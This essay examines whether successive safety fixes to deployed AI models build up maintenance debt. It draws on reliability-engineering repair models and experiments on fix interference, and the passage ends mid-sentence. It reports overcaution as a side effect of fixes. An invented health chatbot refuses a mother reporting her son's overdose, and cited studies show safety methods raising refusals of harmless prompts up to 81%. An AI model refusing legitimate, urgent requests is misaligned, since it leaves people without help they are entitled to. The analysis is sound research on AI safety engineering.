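# Do Safety Fixes on Deployed AI Models Build Up Maintenance Debt?

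## Safety fixes on deployed models and the idea of deferred maintenance

Companies that offer AI models to the public keep changing them after release. Some changes add abilities or cut costs. Others are safety fixes, which are meant to remove one unsafe behaviour from a deployed model or the system around it. Most safety fixes are narrow because the developer wants to remove the behaviour quickly without changing anything else. The question is whether these fixes, together with the larger repairs that developers put off, build up hidden liabilities that make the system fail more often later. Engineers describe a similar problem in bridges, roads and buildings whose owners postpone upkeep, and they call the postponed work deferred maintenance.

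Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers health questions. An early safety fix trained it to tell anyone who reports a painkiller overdose which amounts are dangerous and to give them the number of a poison line. Months later, a journalist gets the chatbot to list lethal doses inside a short story, so the company adds a sentence to its standing instructions telling it not to discuss drug doses. This stops the short-story trick, but a mother who types that her son has just taken twelve tablets now gets a refusal. Nobody at the company notices, because the tests for the new instruction contain only short stories. Engineers call this a regression, meaning behaviour that was acceptable before an update and is worse after it. This example is invented, but developers have published accounts of real regressions.

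### How developers change a deployed model

A model update is any change to a deployed model's weights, system prompt, filters or settings, whatever its purpose. A safety fix can take any of these forms, which differ considerably in how quickly they can be deployed and how deeply they change the system.

The quickest fix is an edit to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. An engineer can write a sentence, try it on a few dozen examples, put it live the same day and remove it just as quickly. The edit doesn't change the weights, the billions of numbers from which the model computes its replies, so whatever produced the bad behaviour is still there. The new sentence has to counteract it in every conversation, including long ones and ones where users look for wording that gets around the instruction.

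A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that scores the user's message or the draft reply and blocks whatever scores above a threshold. It also leaves the cause of the problem in place, although a user who talks the model into something harmful still has to get the result past the filter. The threshold is a weak spot. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by Google engineers, points out that engineers often set thresholds by hand, and that an old threshold may no longer fit once the model producing the scores has learned from new data.

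A developer can also change the model's weights through further training. The developer collects examples of the unwanted behaviour, pairs them with better replies (or scores the model's own attempts), and adjusts the weights to make better replies more likely. This can change the underlying tendency, but may only suppress that tendency in situations the examples cover. Further training takes more data, computing and testing than a prompt edit. Because the same weights produce everything the model does, the developer cannot confine the change to the problem being fixed.

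*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "patch" that is a hybrid of a prompt edit and retraining. The patch is a short prefix attached to every input, and training adjusts the prefix while leaving the model unchanged. For LLaMA-2, an older open model from Meta, the prefix adds 0.003% to the number of parameters. It steers the model towards the behaviour of a safer reference model. On toxicity, bias and the refusal of harmful requests, the patched models improved about as much as models with stronger safety training.

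Replacing the whole model is the slowest and most expensive fix, but it is the only one that can remove a problem caused by the original training. Arif and colleagues justified their patch by arguing that major version updates are costly and infrequent, which leaves deployed models with known safety gaps in the meantime. Updates are no longer infrequent at the largest developers. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 two months after GPT-5.5, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release*. A replacement can also raise safety concerns of its own, which led OpenAI to decide in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News's *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

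A new version does not always replace the old one everywhere. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) describes new versions of two models, Sol and Luna, that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT, while the July versions of the same two models kept running in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol to avoid romantic roleplay as part of its safeguards for younger users, and the updated Sol reached only the Chat part of ChatGPT, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). Perhaps a coding agent does not need that training. Still, the "model" being fixed may be several models, each with its own history of fixes.

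### What counts as deferred maintenance

US federal agencies have to report deferred maintenance on their buildings and equipment. *Statement of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 42* (2012) defines deferred maintenance and repairs as work that an agency did not perform when it should have, or when it had scheduled it, and has put off to a future period. The backlog is the total cost of all such work at a given date. An agency may estimate it by inspecting each asset and pricing the repairs it needs, or by comparing actual spending with a forecast of what upkeep should have cost over the asset's life.

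Under the rule, the managers of each agency decide what condition is acceptable, so the same roof can be in one agency's backlog and not in another's. The rule also does not count upgrades as maintenance. An upgrade is work that equips a building for needs different from, or much greater than, its current use. By that definition, a lot of AI safety work would be upgrades. For example, when a chatbot gains the ability to browse the web and act on what it finds, it needs protection against instructions hidden in web pages. An accountant would call that protection an upgrade, even though users can lose files if the chatbot lacks it.

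There is also a physical difference, because a bridge rusts if left alone, while a model's weights stay the same. If a deployed model becomes less safe, either someone changed it or its surroundings changed, such as through new users, new attacks, or new tools attached to it. Sculley and colleagues did count changes in a system's surroundings as a source of upkeep, because the outside world is rarely stable and a system that interacts with it needs continual adjustment. Still, anyone who uses the word "maintenance" for AI models has to show where the decay comes from.

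### From software debt to safety debt

Software does not physically decay either, but programmers have their own metaphor for postponed work, now called technical debt. Ward Cunningham introduced it in a 1992 report on WyCash, a large financial application, according to his list of *Papers, Talks and Position Statements*. He argued that shipping code that is not quite right is like borrowing money. It speeds up development and does no harm if the programmers soon rewrite the code. If they don't, the time they later spend working around the flaws is like interest on the debt.

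If a company retires a program before anyone needs to modify it, the shortcut saved work and the debt never comes due. This exception to the metaphor matters for models that are used for only a few months.

Sculley and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning in 2015. Their central observation was that the parts of a learned system are not cleanly separated. An engineer can often change one module of ordinary software and leave the rest alone, but in a model that combines many input signals, changing one signal can alter the weight the model gives to all the others. Changes to training settings or data selection can have the same effect. They named this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

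They also described a pattern called the correction cascade, which closely resembles a stack of safety fixes. A team has a model that solves problem A and needs a solution to a slightly different problem. It can quickly train a second model that takes the first one's output and learns a small correction. When a third problem comes up, the team adds another correction on top of the second. Each layer depends on the exact errors of the layer below, so improving any one component can eventually make the whole system worse. Sculley and colleagues called this an improvement deadlock, and suggested either teaching the original model the corrections directly or building a separate model.

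The paper reports engineering experience. It contains no measurements of how often cascades deadlock, and it predates chatbots built on large language models. It acknowledges that technical debt has no strict metric that a team could track over time. It also warns that moving quickly does not show that a team's debt is low, because the full effects appear only later. This warning is fair, but it makes the idea hard to refute.

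Both versions of the metaphor concern cost and speed. Jane Cleland-Huang and Michael Vierhauser, software engineers at the University of Notre Dame, applied it to physical danger in *Discovering, Analyzing, and Managing Safety Stories in Agile Projects* (2018). The paper describes Dronology, a system that controls several drones at once for emergency services. Early versions could fly many drones together, but the team needed more time to develop collision avoidance it trusted. To continue field tests in the meantime, the team temporarily banned overlapping flight routes. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser called the missing work safety debt, which they defined as "unfulfilled safety obligations caused by prioritization decisions" that let a team release working software before it meets its safety requirements.

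The no-overlap rule is a reasonable stopgap. It keeps drones apart as long as people follow it, but it limits what they can do. The same project had a more serious problem with a feature for handing control to a human pilot. The feature had passed its tests and worked on numerous flights, until a new operator took over with the throttle in its lowest position and the drone fell 30 metres and broke. The team's short-term fix was to train operators. The lasting fix, a drone that hovers in place at handover, was still an open design problem when the team wrote about the project. No one had listed this hazard before the crash, and it was not safety debt under the wording of the 2018 definition, because no one had decided to postpone it.

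*Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt* (Wallich and Douglas, 2026) defines AI safety debt more broadly, as the cost of closing all the gaps that have built up between the safety approach an AI system has and the one it needs. This definition doesn't require a decision to postpone work, so it includes unknown gaps. It also includes gaps that open because the system became more capable, which the federal accounting rule would leave out.

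The debt has three parts: principal, interest and exposure. Software engineers already used the first two. *Assessing Smart Contracts Security Technical Debts* (2021), a paper on programs that run on blockchains, defines the principal as the value of the gap between the ideal decision and the actual one, and the interest as the additional effort needed to close that gap. Exposure, the added part, is the harm that an open gap can do before anyone closes it. In the chatbot example, the principal is the work of training the model to distinguish a short story from an emergency. Interest accrues if the company writes further instructions that depend on the ban on doses, because removing the ban later would mean rechecking all of them. The exposure is the possible harm to the mother with the sick child, who never agreed to take on the debt.

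She also illustrates one reason Wallich and Douglas think safety debt is harder to manage than technical debt: the harm falls largely on third parties. Their other reasons are that capabilities and uses shift unpredictably, that closing a gap may require solving an open scientific problem, and that adversaries, or AI systems themselves, may exploit it. They want developers to track the debt in a register. They argue in a position paper that the debt is accumulating rapidly, but they don't measure the rate.

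The wider literature also names many types of technical debt but offers few measurements of whether it grows. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies and identifies 31 types of debt, which it links to 6 safety hazards and 12 security vulnerabilities. It also notes that existing research rarely examines how accumulated debt degrades safety and security over time.

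### Four claims that can be tested separately

"Safety fixes build up debt" runs together several claims, and some could be true while others are false.

The *interference claim* is that a new safety fix weakens earlier ones, as the ban on doses did. A researcher can test this by applying several fixes to one model in sequence and rerunning the tests for the first fix after each later one. If scores on those tests fell steadily, and by more than they ordinarily vary between runs, that would support the claim. If the scores hold or improve, the claim is wrong for that kind of fix. It could well be true for retraining but not for filters, so each kind of fix needs to be tested separately.

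The *wear claim* is that ordinary updates, made for reasons unrelated to safety, weaken earlier safety training. Researchers use the term "forgetting" for the loss of a trained behaviour through training on something else, and it is the closest thing in a model to physical wear. To test the claim, they can train a safe model on harmless material, such as customer-service dialogues, and compare how often it complies with dangerous requests before and after. A rise would support the claim, and no change across many kinds of harmless training would count against it. The size of the effect matters as much as its existence, because a loss that developers can easily prevent is hardly a debt.

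The *backlog claim* is that safety gaps take more effort to close the longer they are left open, much as interest adds to a debt. Testing it requires comparing the hours, examples or computing needed to close the same gap early and late. Rising effort would support the claim, while flat or falling effort would undermine it. A fall is quite possible, since tools improve and the next model may not have the gap. However, Wallich and Douglas argue that developers often choose safety measures that do not scale to more advanced and less transparent models. If so, the same gap can be harder to close in a new model.

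The *failure claim*, that systems with more accumulated fixes or open gaps fail more often later, matters most to users. Testing it requires a failure rate, measured per conversation or per hour of use, or per test case where only tests exist, because a raw count of incidents will rise with the number of users even if the model gets safer. The claim would gain support if systems with more fixes or open gaps later failed at a higher rate than others of similar ability and use. An equal or lower rate would be evidence against it. Even a clear correlation would need careful interpretation, because developers apply the most fixes to the systems that were failing most to begin with, and the developers who looked hardest for gaps may have the longest lists of them.

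### The rival view

Many developers would argue the opposite, that fixes add up and make models safer. In their view, each failure produces test cases and training examples, the next model learns from all of them, and the temporary patches disappear with the old model.

There is evidence for the rival view that safeguards are becoming more robust. In October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to better recognise users in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65–80%. This is a large gain, but the figure covers only the behaviour that the fix targeted, and interference would show up in other behaviours. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) expresses the same view when it calls the safeguards built for the July 2026 launch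 "our most robust yet", but this describes the defences, not how often they fail. Arif and colleagues describe their patches as composable, meaning that a developer can combine them. If that holds when many patches are combined, it is direct evidence against the claim that fixes interfere with one another.

The rival view is also compatible with some interference. Suppose a fix removes 80 harmful replies per million conversations but brings back 10 of a kind that an earlier fix had removed. The new fix has interfered with the earlier one, but there are still 70 fewer harmful replies per million. For the debt view to hold, the losses must grow as fixes accumulate until they exceed the gains, or the 10 replies that return must be much worse than the 80 that were removed. The rival view would be supported if the failure rate fell across successive versions on a broad set of tests that includes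 the old problems, without a rising cost per fix. If the rate fell only on whatever the developer fixed last and rose slowly elsewhere, that would count against the rival view.

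## Mathematical models of repair and backlog

Since at least 1960, reliability engineers have modeled how a repair changes a machine's later chance of failing. Their models are useful here because each one gives the conditions under which repairs leave a system better or worse. Engineers built most of them for hardware, so applying them to a language model requires checking which assumptions still hold.

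### Failure rates that change with age

The basic quantity is the failure rate at a given age. It counts only the items that have survived to that age, and gives the share of them that fail per unit of time. For disk drives, a rate of 0.02 per year means that about 20 out of 1,000 drives of that age fail within a year, as *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) explains. Engineers often describe how this rate changes with a formula called the Weibull:

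h(t) = (β/η) × (t/η)^(β−1)

Here t is the age and h(t) is the failure rate at that age. The scale η (eta) is the age by which about 63% of items have failed. The shape parameter β (beta) determines whether the rate rises or falls with age. Doubling the age multiplies the rate by 2^(β−1). If β is 2, an item twice as old fails at twice the rate, as happens with wear. If β is 1, age makes no difference, as with accidents. If β is 0.5, doubling the age cuts the rate by about 30%, which is typical when defective items fail early. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of car fuel pumps with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 8,000 hours. At 800 hours of use a year, about 30% of the pumps fail within five years.

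The failure rate of many products follows what engineers call the bathtub curve, after its shape. NIST describes a rate that starts high and falls rapidly, typically for several weeks to a few months, then stays flat for a long time, and finally rises as materials wear out.

Applying the curve to a language model requires a definition of age. Even between updates, the failure rate can rise for months as attackers share jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. A Weibull curve fitted to those months would have a shape parameter above 1. Testing the claim that updates cause wear requires measuring age in updates instead. A failure rate that rises over calendar time is therefore weak evidence of such wear unless the comparison holds attacks constant.

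### Perfect, minimal and imperfect repair

The Weibull curve describes an item up to its first failure. To model what happens afterwards, engineers have to make an assumption about what a repair does. A perfect repair leaves the system "as good as new", as when the owner replaces the whole machine. A minimal repair leaves it "as bad as old", meaning that it works again but fails at the same rate as just before the breakdown. The usual example is a mechanic replacing one minor part in a machine that has many. Barlow and Hunter (1960) introduced minimal repair in *Optimum Preventive Maintenance Policies*, while working out how to service equipment so that it runs as much of the time as possible.

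Many safety fixes should be close to minimal repairs. A filter rule that blocks one jailbreak leaves all the others in place, so the total failure rate barely changes. Replacing the model is closer to a perfect repair. In *Imperfect repair*, Brown and Proschan combined the two by assuming that each repair is perfect with probability p and otherwise minimal. If p is 10%, there are on average nine minimal repairs between perfect ones. An AI developer who patches a model many times and then replaces it follows a similar pattern, except that the replacements are scheduled rather than random.

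Repairs can also fall between the two extremes. Kijima (1989), in *Some results for repairable systems with general repair*, described them with a "virtual age", the age of an unrepaired system that would fail at the same rate:

V(n) = V(n−1) + qX(n)

V(n) is the virtual age after the nth repair, X(n) is the time since the previous repair, and q is the share of the ageing over that time that the repair does not undo. A lower q means a better repair. Kijima let q vary from one repair to the next, but a constant value is enough to show the idea.

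In this invented example, a pump fails after 10 months and again 6 months after its first repair. Its shape parameter is 2 and its scale parameter is 20 months, so its monthly failure rate is its virtual age in months divided by 200.

| q | Virtual age after first repair | Virtual age after second repair | Failure rate just after second repair | Chance of failing again within 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
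| 0 (perfect) | 0 months | 0 months | 0% per month | 9% |
| 0.5 | 5 months | 8 months | 4% per month | 28% |
| 1 (minimal) | 10 months | 16 months | 8% per month | 43% |
| 1.5 | 15 months | 24 months | 12% per month | 56% |

The last row goes beyond the original model, which limits q to values from 0 to 1. Kaminskiy and Krivtsov (2010), in *G1-Renewal Process as Repairable System Model*, describe a q above 1 as "worse-than-old" repair, where the repair does damage. The pump in the example is 16 months old but fails like one that is 24 months old. Badía, Berrade and colleagues studied when to replace such systems, and give undertrained operators and low-quality spare parts as causes. If safety fixes build up debt by interfering with one another, they are worse-than-old repairs.

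Kijima also proposed a second version, V(n) = q(V(n−1) + X(n)), in which a repair can undo both old and recent damage. If a repair happens every 10 months and q is 0.5, the virtual age in the first version rises by 5 months with each repair, without limit. In the second version, it is 5 months after the first repair, 7.5 after the second and 8.75 after the third, and it never passes 10. For a language model, this suggests asking whether a fix can undo old damage. An edit to the system prompt cannot restore safety training that an earlier update weakened, but retraining on examples of every past failure might.

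Virtual age fits language models badly in two other ways. If the failure rate doesn't depend on age (a shape of 1), changing the virtual age has no effect, so the virtual-age model cannot represent a harmful fix. And while the failure rate is still falling, setting a product back to a younger age, even to "as good as new", makes it worse, as *Modeling Repairs of Systems with a Bathtub-Shaped Failure Rate Function* (2012) points out. The paper instead has a perfect repair move the product to the age at which early failures end. A newly trained AI model probably has early failures too, since the public has not yet found its flaws. If the hardware timing carried over to AI, which is not a safe assumption, models that developers replace every few months could spend most of their service in this early phase.

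A new model may not start at age zero either. If the developer reuses the old training data, or trains the new model on the old one's replies, some old flaws can come back.

The rival view, that fixes add up to safer models, requires a repair that leaves the system better than new, which virtual age cannot express. Kaminskiy and Krivtsov allow for this by having each repair multiply the expected time to the next failure by a constant factor. They fitted their model to a published record of 12 successive gaps between failures, which lengthened unevenly from 3 units of time to 45. In the best fit, each repair lengthened the expected gap by about 23%.

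### Repairs that remove faults or add them

Software engineers usually model failures using the number of faults in a program rather than its age. In the Jelinski-Moranda model, one of the oldest, a program starts with a fixed number of faults, all equally likely to cause a failure. The model assumes that programmers correct each fault as soon as it causes a failure and never add a new one. A program that starts with 10 faults therefore fails at 60% of its original rate after four corrections. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025), a study of outages in machine-learning services, counts more than a hundred models in this general family, which statisticians call reliability growth models, and describes them as modelling only how reliability grows, never how it declines. These models formalize the rival view, but they can't be evidence for it because they assume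 that repairs only improve reliability.

*A bathtub pattern for repairable systems* (Langston, Finkelstein and Cha, 2025) models both improvement and decline. In the early stage, such as software testing before release, the failure rate is proportional to L − N, where L is the number of defects at the start and N is the number of repairs so far. In the middle stage, repairs are minimal, meaning that each one returns the system to its condition just before the failure. In the late stage, the failure rate is proportional to 1 + αN, where N counts only the repairs in that stage, so every repair raises the rate a little.

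In the late stage, more failures lead to more repairs, which cause more failures. If a system would fail once a month without this effect, and each repair raises the failure rate by 10% of its original value (α = 0.1), the formula in Langston and colleagues gives about 23 expected failures in the first year and about 100 by the end of the second, compared with 12 and 24 without the effect. This is roughly what people fear when they talk about safety debt. However, the paper is theoretical, and nothing in it implies that language models ever reach this stage.

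A repair may also help at first but make the system less reliable later. The 1981 paper *Optimal Preventive Maintenance Policies for Repairable Systems* assumes that each repair improves the system but also shifts the whole failure-rate curve upwards. A developer who tested such a fix on the day of release would see only the improvement.

Suppose each fix removes one fault and has a probability r of adding another, equally harmful one. The expected number of faults then falls by 1 − r with each fix, so the AI model gets safer over time as long as r is below 1, even if a third of all fixes introduce a new fault. When faults are equally harmful, the debt view therefore holds only if the damage per fix grows.

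### Counting conflicts between fixes

The damage might grow partly because each new fix can interfere with more earlier fixes. A model with n fixes has n(n−1)/2 pairs of fixes. Suppose that one fix weakens the other in 2% of pairs. This figure is invented, and a real one would have to come from experiments that apply several fixes to one model. Ten fixes would make 45 pairs and 0.9 expected conflicts, while fifty would make 1,225 pairs and 24.5 expected conflicts, about 27 times as many.

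The same arithmetic gives a break-even point. If 2% of pairs conflict, the fifty-first fix forms 50 new pairs and creates one expected conflict. If a conflict does as much harm as the original problem, that fix creates as many problems as it solves on average, while earlier fixes are a net gain. If only 0.1% of pairs conflict, the break-even point is at about 1,000 fixes, and few models are likely to carry that many at once. The debt view therefore depends heavily on the conflict rate, which counting pairs cannot determine.

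The count also assumes that every pair is equally likely to conflict, which is doubtful. Two instructions about drug doses are more likely to conflict than one about drug doses and one about election dates. If each fix can conflict with only a few closely related fixes, the number of conflicts grows in proportion to the number of fixes. Retraining could cause more conflicts between unrelated fixes than prompt edits do, because all fixes made by retraining share the same weights. Sculley and colleagues' principle that changing anything changes everything suggests that counting pairs may also miss some problems, because three fixes can cause a problem that no two of them cause.

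Developers can also find and remove conflicts between fixes by rerunning the tests for all earlier fixes after each new one, without testing every pair separately. Fifty fixes require 1,225 reruns in total, which is little work for a computer, but the reruns find only conflicts that the tests cover.

### How a backlog grows

The models so far concern repairs that someone has made. For repairs that an owner has put off, simple bookkeeping gives

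B(t+1) = (1+g)B(t) + d − s

where B(t) is the backlog at the start of year t, g is the yearly growth in the cost of old work, d is the cost of work that newly comes due during the year, and s is what the owner spends on repairs. This is the arithmetic of a loan, with g as the interest rate.

Suppose the backlog is 100, g is 5%, and both d and s are 20. The owner spends enough to cover the new work each year, but the old work gets 5% more expensive every year, so the backlog grows to 105 after one year and about 163 after ten. The owner may think the backlog is stable because spending matches the cost of the new work. To hold the backlog at 100, the owner has to spend 25 a year from the start: 20 for the new work and 5 for the growth of the old. If the owner waits ten years, holding the backlog at 163 takes about 28 a year.

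When g is positive, small differences in spending lead to very different backlogs. An owner who spends 24 a year has a backlog of about 113 after ten years, which grows faster every year. One who spends 26 has a backlog of about 87, which shrinks faster every year until it is gone.

A negative g reverses this. If old work gets 20% cheaper every year, spending 20 a year brings the backlog down from 100 to about 11 in ten years. Even if the owner spends 4 less than the cost of new work each year, the backlog settles near 20. The backlog claim is therefore equivalent to the claim that g is positive. That is plausible for a leaking roof, because water damages the floors below, but for AI safety g could be positive or negative. It may also vary from gap to gap, in which case the gaps that get cheaper to fix disappear and those that get more expensive make up most of the remaining backlog.

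The other terms are just as unsteady in AI. New work (d) jumps when a model gains an ability such as browsing the web, or when attackers invent a new method. A replacement model can remove part of the backlog at once, or add gaps that nobody has found yet.

The equation also measures the work needed to close gaps, not the harm those gaps could cause. A gap that takes an hour to close may be more dangerous than one that takes a year. The failure claim therefore doesn't follow from the backlog claim without separate evidence that systems with larger backlogs fail more often.

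### Applying the models to AI systems

Researchers have begun to fit some of these curves to AI. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks) has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. An agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks would then succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks. Later analyses fitted Weibull curves and found shape parameters between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and Ord concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on.

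*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a mixture of tasks can produce the same curve. If each task has its own constant failure rate, agents fail at the hard ones early, and the average rate falls because mostly easy ones remain. "Age" in this work means progress through a task, so the work doesn't directly show whether a deployed model gets less safe over months. But the same objection applies to comparisons of deployed models by age. If developers withdraw their worst models early, the models still in service after a year will look safer than new ones, even if no single model has improved.

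In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) come closest to what a test of the debt view would need. They count retraining, policy changes and tighter controls as repairs, and propose comparing failures before and after a repair. Their only analysis of field data covers driverless cars in California, where companies report every time a car leaves autonomous mode (a disengagement). From December 2017 to November 2019, disengagements per mile fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% a month at Pony AI. Waymo's rate fell by about 2% a month, too little to distinguish from no change, and Zoox's was flat.

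None of the four companies clearly got worse, although all were presumably changing their software throughout. This fits the rival view better than the debt view, but the evidence is modest because a disengagement is not a crash, and a company can lower its rate by choosing easier routes. Raw counts are also misleading here. Waymo had the most disengagements, 224 against Zoox's 58, but its rate per mile was about a seventh of Zoox's.

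For language models, it is hard even to define what counts as a failure. Ordinary software fails when it violates its specification, but *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that language models have no explicit specification. A company that counted only harmful answers would record the ban on drug doses as a success and would not count the refusal to the mother as a failure.

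Rare failure rates are also hard to estimate, because the precision of an estimate depends on the number of failures, not the number of tests. NIST considers a test in which 5 of 10 items fail more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 fail. A developer whose model gives a seriously harmful reply once in a million conversations would need many millions of conversations both before and after an update to tell whether the rate had changed. Large developers have that much traffic, but according to Pan and colleagues, outside researchers lack a public record for AI agents that lists each failure with the software version and the amount of use.

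## Experiments that apply several safety fixes to one model

Few researchers have applied several safety fixes to one model and measured how often the fixes conflict. The most direct attempt is in the patching paper by Arif and colleagues, first posted in November 2025. There is much more research on correcting thousands of facts in a model and on removing unwanted knowledge from it, and both kinds of research show what happens when small changes accumulate.

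### Three patches on one small model

A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers. The patch is a prefix of 50 such lists, called virtual tokens, which don't correspond to actual words. Training starts from the numbers for an ordinary instruction to give safe responses and adjusts them in two stages. The first stage trains the patch to make the model reproduce safe replies from the reference model. The text is then fluent, but the model favours a safe reply over an unsafe one only about half the time, no better than chance. The second stage, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of replies to the same prompt to adjust the patch so that the model favours the safe one. On its own, this stage reduces toxicity but makes the text much less fluent, so Arif and colleagues use both.

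They tested three fixes on Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, targeting first toxic language, then gender bias, then compliance with harmful requests. They combined the fixes in three ways. Sequential training trained one patch on each risk in turn. Stacking trained a separate patch for each risk and used them together. Merging averaged the numbers in three separately trained patches. In the results below, the toxic rate is the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic reply in 25 attempts, and a lower bias score is better.

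| Patches on the model | Toxic rate | Gender-bias score | Harmful requests answered safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.66 | 10% |
| Toxicity patch only | 43% | – | – |
| Sequential training on all three risks | 85% | 0.18 | 94% |
| Three stacked patches | 93% | 0.22 | 100% |
| Average of three patches | 99% | 0.56 | 8% |

The later fixes undid most of the toxicity fix. The first patch alone lowered the toxic rate by 57 percentage points, but only 15 points of that reduction remained after sequential training and 7 after stacking. With sequential training, the rate rose from 43% to 85%, which means about 50 more of the 120 toxicity prompts got a toxic reply. That is too many to blame on chance, so the later fixes clearly interfered with the first. Yet the sequential and stacked patches both left the model safer on every measure than it was with no patch, as the rival view would predict.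 Averaging the patches removed nearly all the gains, although the drop in safe answers from 10% to 8% is only about two of the 77 requests.

One possible remedy is replay, which mixes examples from earlier fixes into later training. Arif and colleagues describe sequential training with and without replay, but they report only one sequential result and don't say whether it used replay. The stacked patches did use replay, at 50% in the first stage and 25% in the second, and still lost most of the toxicity gain. Stacking also leaves the numbers in the toxicity patch unchanged, so later training cannot have overwritten them. Presumably the model responds differently to that patch when other patches are added.

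Elsewhere, the paper gives a toxic rate of 18.3%, not 43%, for a single toxicity patch on the same model. The 18.3% figure comes from 5 replies per prompt instead of 25, so each prompt has fewer chances to draw a toxic reply. The number of replies can't fully explain the gap, because another table gives 12.5% with 25 replies. The patch in the three-step test was probably a weaker one from a separate training run.

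The experiment represents current AI systems poorly. The patch has only 0.2 million adjustable numbers, which may be too few to hold three fixes, while retraining can spread them over billions of weights. The experiment also used one small, old model, addressed the risks in only one order, and used between 77 and 144 prompts per risk. Its final figures do not show whether the bias training or the refusal training damaged the toxicity fix more.

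A separate test partly supports the claim that developers can combine patches. Arif and colleagues joined a toxicity patch and a bias patch at deployment, with a separator between them and no further training. The toxic rate was 0% in either order, but this is weak evidence about interference because the bias patch alone had already cut the rate from 55% to 0%. The share of sentences with gendered words was 34% with no patch and 0.8% with the bias patch alone. With both patches, it was 5.6% when the toxicity patch came first and 28% when the bias patch came first, so putting the bias patch first removed most of its effect.

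### Defences that worsen other risks

The bias patch happened to reduce toxicity, but a fix can also make another risk worse. *Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing such effects, distinguishes conflicts between combined defences from a single defence's side effects on other risks. Side effects are easier to measure, and they indicate how a later fix might affect an earlier one.

*One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) measured the side effects of safety defences in 32 models with between 1 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model had one defence, against harmful content, bias or leaks of private data. The team trained 18 of the models and took the other 14 from the researchers who had developed the defences. They compared each model with its undefended version on the risks that the defence did not target. The risk rose significantly in 83 of the 166 usable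 comparisons, fell in 45, and showed no clear change in 38.

A defence's effect on other risks depended on what it targeted. Among the 18 models the team trained, defences against harmful content lowered other risks in 17 comparisons and raised them in 9, while defences against bias raised other risks in 22 comparisons and lowered them in 8.

Conflicts appeared in half of all comparisons, but this rate is not directly comparable to the invented 2% rate in the earlier break-even calculation. That calculation assumed that each conflict did as much harm as the original problem, and it ignored fixes that help each other. Many of the measured changes are small. Even a tiny shift could count as significant if it was consistent, because the test compared five pairs of runs that differed only in the random choices made while generating replies. For example, one model's error rate at recognising stereotypes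 fell by less than 2% of its earlier value, and this counted as a significant improvement.

Some side effects were large and easy to miss. In one Mistral model, a defence against harmful content raised the leakage of email addresses by 60% under a method designed to extract them. Leakage in response to direct requests for private information did not change, so a developer who reran only those requests would have concluded that the fix had no effect on privacy.

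Meng and colleagues tested whether further training of any kind would do the same damage, which would support the wear claim instead. In four cases, they gave the undefended models a similar amount of training on school mathematics. The defences had raised the other risk by 20–56%. The mathematics training lowered it in two cases and raised it about a third as much as the defences had in the other two. Ordinary training therefore accounts for some of the damage, but the content of the defence seems to matter more.

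Fixes against harmful replies can also make a model refuse harmless requests, as the ban on drug doses did. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, tested six published safety methods on the chat version of Llama-2-7B. All six increased the share of harmless prompts that the model refused in a test called XSTest, from 8% to between 19% and 81%. The method that caused the most needless refusals also cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 24% to 2%, so a developer who tested only jailbreaks would have seen a large improvement and missed the added refusals.

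Zhao and colleagues then designed two opposing fixes to work together. They trained one copy of the model away from harmful answers and another towards them, which removed its tendency to refuse. They subtracted the original model's weights from those of each copy to get two sets of weight changes. Before adding both sets to the original model, they discarded many of the changes and limited the overlap between the weights that mattered most to each fix. Jailbreak success fell to 7% and needless refusals to 3%. Developers can therefore avoid at least some conflicts between fixes by planning for them.

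### Thousands of corrections to the weights

Model-editing studies have applied far more changes to one model than any study of safety fixes has. An edit corrects a single fact, such as who holds a political office, by making a small, calculated change to the model's weights. In sequential editing, researchers apply each new edit to the already edited model, much as a developer releases one safety fix after another.

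A widely used family of methods treats part of the model as a lookup table. A matrix of weights W turns a key (numbers that represent "the United States", for example) into a value (numbers that lead the model to name the president). The method looks for the change Δ to the original weights W₀ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ₁‖(W₀ + Δ)K − V‖² + λ₂‖(W₀ + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

K and V hold the keys and values of the new facts, so the first term is the error on the edits. K₀ and V₀ hold the keys and values of facts the model should keep, so the second term measures the damage to those facts. The two λs set how much each term counts.

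*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared solving for all edits jointly with making them one at a time. On an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, two leading methods failed after about 2,000 sequential edits, while solving for all edits jointly still worked at 10,000.

They traced the difference to the size of the weights. If a method ignores earlier edits, the size can grow in proportion to the number of edits. If it protects earlier edits, the growth is at most logarithmic, which is much slower. The joint solution stays below a fixed limit. Liu and colleagues then built a sequential method that, under certain conditions, arrives at the same weights as the joint solution:

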